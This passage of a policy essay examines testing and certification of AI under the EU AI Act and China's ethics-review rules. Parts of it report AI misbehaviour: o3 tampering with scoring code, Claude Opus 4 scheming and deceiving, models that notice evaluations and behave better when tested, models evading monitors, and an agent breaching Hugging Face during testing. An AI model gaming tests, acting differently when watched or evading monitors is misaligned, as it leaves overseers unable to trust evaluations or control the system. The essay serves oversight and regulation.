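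The Commission can extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments. Capacity is already a problem, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the Act. It lets notified bodies for regulated products assess the AI in those products if the bodies meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

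### What the assessor examines

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act from a law firm, includes both procedures. Internal control, in Annex VI, has three steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
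3. It checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility. The tests happen before these three steps and are recorded in the documentation, which must describe the test procedures and data, the metrics and why they suit the system, and the human oversight measures. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. For the recruitment agent, the part on oversight could contain a trial with planted errors, or only two pages arguing that recruiters can override the ranking. No outsider would read either unless an authority asked.

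The notified body procedure, in Annex VII, goes further:

1. The provider applies to a body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The body assesses the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with access to training and test data where necessary. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.
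4. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
5. It issues a certificate, or refuses and gives detailed reasons.
6. It audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. Roughly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance do not count. Providers who use a notified body must also report to it any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

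Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. Internal control produces no certificate, so the assessment has no expiry date. The provider of a recruitment tool that never changes substantially could still rely on its 2027 assessment in 2040.

### A self-certified emotion detector

Little is known yet about how self-assessment works in practice. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports the most complete published trial. The system it tested comes from an art installation in which a webcam reads viewers' faces and the film changes with their emotions. The assessment used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

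The original system recognised four emotions with 54% accuracy, which looked passable against 25% for guessing. Technical tests then showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The system was barely distinguishing between the emotions, which an earlier assessment based mainly on documents had missed.

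The researchers then built a larger model and trained it on more varied faces, with labels for sex, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above a minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the system met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness.

This is good evidence that self-assessment can improve a system, since people who could change the model found a serious fault and repaired it. The pass itself proves less. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%, which the researchers left unresolved because they found no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. Accuracy also differed by 7.85 percentage points between racial groups, which they judged acceptable, though another assessor might not have. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, the new model's confidence is about ten points too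 high, whereas the old model's was too low.

Autischer and colleagues checked only two of the questionnaire's six dimensions, for lack of time. The four they skipped included "autonomy and control", the one closest to human oversight. They say the exercise does not establish legal conformity, because the questionnaire is not a harmonised standard. Since emotion recognition is a biometric use, the provider would need a notified body anyway.

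### Ethics committees in China

China's trial measures on AI ethics review put the first assessment even earlier, before a project starts. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an English translation of the final text, which ten government bodies announced on 3 April 2026. The Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives 20 March as the date of issue.

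Universities, companies and other organisations that do AI research or development with ethical risks must apply to their own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if they lack a suitable one. At least five members must attend a full review, and a decision is due within 30 days. On controllability, reviewers consider three things:

- whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference;
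- whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation;
- whether plans exist for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

Outside experts then re-examine three kinds of development: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. China Electronics News lists the same three categories. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable, and the committee must base its final decision on their view. Follow-up reviews normally take place at least every six months for these projects and at least every twelve months for others.

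The final text keeps essentially the same list of three categories as the August 2025 draft, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates. One change strengthens independence, because a service centre may no longer both review and re-examine the same project. Two others weaken the content. The draft called for developers to be able to take timely remedial measures in an emergency, whereas in the final text the criterion is whether they have written a plan. The draft also required applicants to assess risks from misuse and abuse, but the final text mentions only the risks of the expected application.

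The criteria contain no metric, method or pass mark, so Geopolitechs seems generous in calling them an "operationalized indicator system". At the application stage, there may be no system to test. A committee can judge a plan to make an agent interruptible, but only a follow-up review could show whether the agent stops when interrupted. Many chatbots may also go without expert review, since the measures allow this where a filing or licensing procedure already covers ethics. The details may change, because the government is piloting the scheme in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

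### Independence, access and cost

An outside assessor can miss violations if it checks too little. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory but never examined the business records or had the implants tested. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the law at the time required neither check unless the notified body had evidence that something was wrong. EU law now requires notified bodies for higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act mentions periodic audits but not unannounced ones.

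Who pays the assessor also matters. Companies in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. Under Annex VII, the provider chooses the notified body, so it can favour a lenient one. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to entrust third-party assessments to a notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This is closer to the design of the Gujarat experiment, though the provider still pays the body directly.

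Government institutes and non-profit evaluators do most of the outside testing of the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. METR and Apollo Research do similar work privately. These organizations have much more relevant expertise than a typical product certifier, but they have mostly depended on agreements with the developers. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. In the same year, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic was free to ignore this advice, but it reported that it had largely fixed the problem and released a later version.

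Limited access also limits what testers can find. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect, and it counts against making access to the model a last resort.

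| Tester | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (Annex VI) | Complete | None | Its own decision |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Documents and data; the model's internals as a last resort | Provider chooses and pays it | Can refuse a certificate |
| Chinese ethics committee | Project plan and risk assessment | Usually part of the applicant | Can refuse or suspend a project |
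| Chinese expert group | Project materials and the committee's opinion | Set up by the authorities | Committee must base its decision on the group's view |
| Government institute or non-profit evaluator | Mostly what the developer grants | Fairly high | Usually none |

A combination of developer testing and independent checks would probably work best. Developers could run most of the tests, because they have the access and computing power, and record the results before release. An evaluator chosen and paid by the authority could then repeat a random tenth of the tests with its own test material. A company that misrepresented its results would not know which ones the evaluator would check, and the scarce experts would not have to repeat every test.

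### Whether the test measures the legal property

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Accuracy in the emotion study is the share of images on which the model matches a label, and that label typically records what people thought a face expressed rather than what the person felt. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that people often feel angry without scowling and scowl for other reasons. A model could therefore match every label and still be poor at recognising anger.

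Tests of control can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a law requires that people be able to stop the factory's ordering agent. A tester types "stop" 500 times while the agent is idle or doing easy work, and it obeys every time. This tests whether the agent obeys a clear order that conflicts with nothing. The requirement matters more when a buyer writes "hold on, that price looks wrong" and the agent is one step from finishing an urgent order.

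A score can also reflect cheating. METR found that o3 tried to trick the scoring in 1% to 2% of its task attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its performance. An evaluator who read only the scores would have counted some of these attempts as successes.

Developers can check a test by running it on a system that is known to fail. For example, they could build a version of the ordering agent that ignores stop commands whenever it is close to finishing a task. If this version passes, the test does not reliably measure whether the agent obeys stop commands. Authorities could require this check before they accept a test method, much as laboratories include samples with a known result. The check only covers faults that somebody thought to build in.

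### From the test to ordinary use

Even a valid test shows only how a system performs under the conditions tested. When Autischer and colleagues blurred the test images, accuracy fell to 54.89%, which is below their minimum. They accepted this because the installation can control its camera, and they accepted the lower accuracy for older people because few would come. But if accuracy is about 68% for younger visitors and 46% for those over 70, the average falls below 60% once a little over a third of the audience is over 70. The same software could therefore pass at a festival but fail in a retirement home.

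The system can also change. Medical device manufacturing is traditionally stricter about this. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) considers AI that inspects products such as pacemakers for defects. Manufacturers have to validate inspection software before use and again after any change, so the researchers assume models that stay fixed once in production. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically want 95% confidence that the method is right 99% of the time, which takes 299 trials without an error. The researchers recommend that 25% to 50% of the sample be defective, including borderline cases and, if real defects are lacking, artificial ones.

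A software company that updated its agent every month would need 3,588 such trials a year. These would cost little for a chatbot, but a test that needs trained recruiters or buyers would be expensive, and companies would have good reason to argue that most updates aren't substantial modifications. The recruitment agent also runs on another company's model, which can change without any action by the provider. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access. The agreement could require the model's developer to give notice of each update and keep the old version available while the provider repeats its tests.

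### Models that recognise tests

A more awkward problem is that the model may notice the test. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random evaluation and a random real conversation, the best model rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for chance. More recent models seem to notice more. According to OpenAI's safety test report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated.

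There is some evidence that models can behave better when they think they are being tested, though recognising a test need not change their behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model that passes a recognisable test will behave the same way when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

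### Volkswagen and the ban on defeat devices

Car regulators have dealt with this before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

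American and European law both ban such "defeat devices". The American definition covers a device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to cheat. After the scandal the EU also added tests on public roads, in which new models could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

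The AI Act has no express equivalent of the ban on defeat devices in vehicle emissions law. A ban on designing a model to behave better in tests would be easy to write and would cover a company that did so deliberately. It would be harder to deal with a model that learned the behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Investigators could find and read the instructions in Volkswagen's software, but a neural network has no such line of code, and its developer may not know why it behaves differently in tests.

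Banning models from recognising tests would be a mistake. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model has recognised a test, and the easiest way for a developer to comply would be to train the model not to mention it, which would remove the most useful warning sign evaluators have.

A better approach would follow the definition of a defeat device, which depends on the effect. Suppose an agent may attempt forbidden payments in at most 0.1% of test cases, and the law allows 2.1 times that rate in use. The limit for 20,000 comparable real cases is then 42 attempts. If the company's records show 60, the system fails, and no one has to prove that the model detected the test. The authority could order a repair or recall without finding the developer at fault, and reserve fines for developers who knew about the gap between test and use and hid it.

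Such a rule can be enforced where violations leave a trace and happen often enough to count. It does little about a rare, catastrophic act, because the first one in use would already have done the harm. It also misses violations that monitoring doesn't detect, and a model that behaves differently when watched may be good at avoiding monitors. For those cases the evidence has to come from inside the model, and researchers' tools for getting it are still unreliable.

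### Hidden tests, expiry dates and monitoring

Regulators can make tests harder to recognise by varying them and keeping them secret. They could publish the property, the pass mark and some sample items but hold back the rest, much as driving test candidates know the rules and the standard but not the route. Secrecy is difficult with hosted models because the developer can see everything the tester sends to its servers. Evaluators would need accounts whose traffic the developer doesn't store, or would have to pose as ordinary customers. They should retire an item once it has leaked. They could also start from recordings of real work and see what the model does next, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

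Expiry dates help account for changes to a system, but four or five years is a long time for software that companies replace several times a year. A certificate could instead lapse after a fixed period or when the underlying model changes, whichever comes first, with a short set of repeat tests to renew it. China's six-month interval for follow-up reviews seems closer to the right timescale, at least for agents.

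Of these remedies, only monitoring in use covers real conditions. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If the template required providers to report the same metrics they used in their tests, an inspector could compare the results directly. Collecting only customer complaints would show very little.

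### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and normally allows 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office without undue delay.

There is a dispute over what Article 55 covers. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

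- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a narrow reading, a model that escapes its test environment has not caused an incident if it does no lasting damage. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The duty might therefore not cover the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing internally.

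The broad reading relies on other texts. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that duties can apply before release. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is arguably operating in such conditions. But the Code is voluntary, and the guidelines do not bind a court.

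The broad reading, which includes near misses, serves the purpose of reporting much better. In aviation, a "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable, so a near collision between two airliners counts. The AI Act uses the same phrase for events in which the harm has already happened. If authorities learn only of those events, they can't use near misses to find out which certified systems behave differently outside the test.

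Reporting every odd output would swamp the AI Office, so the reporting duty needs a closed list of incidents. It could cover unauthorised access to outside systems, a halt order that fails, and a model that disables or evades its monitor, even if no one is harmed. Companies may resist because each report is evidence against them. To encourage reporting in aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.
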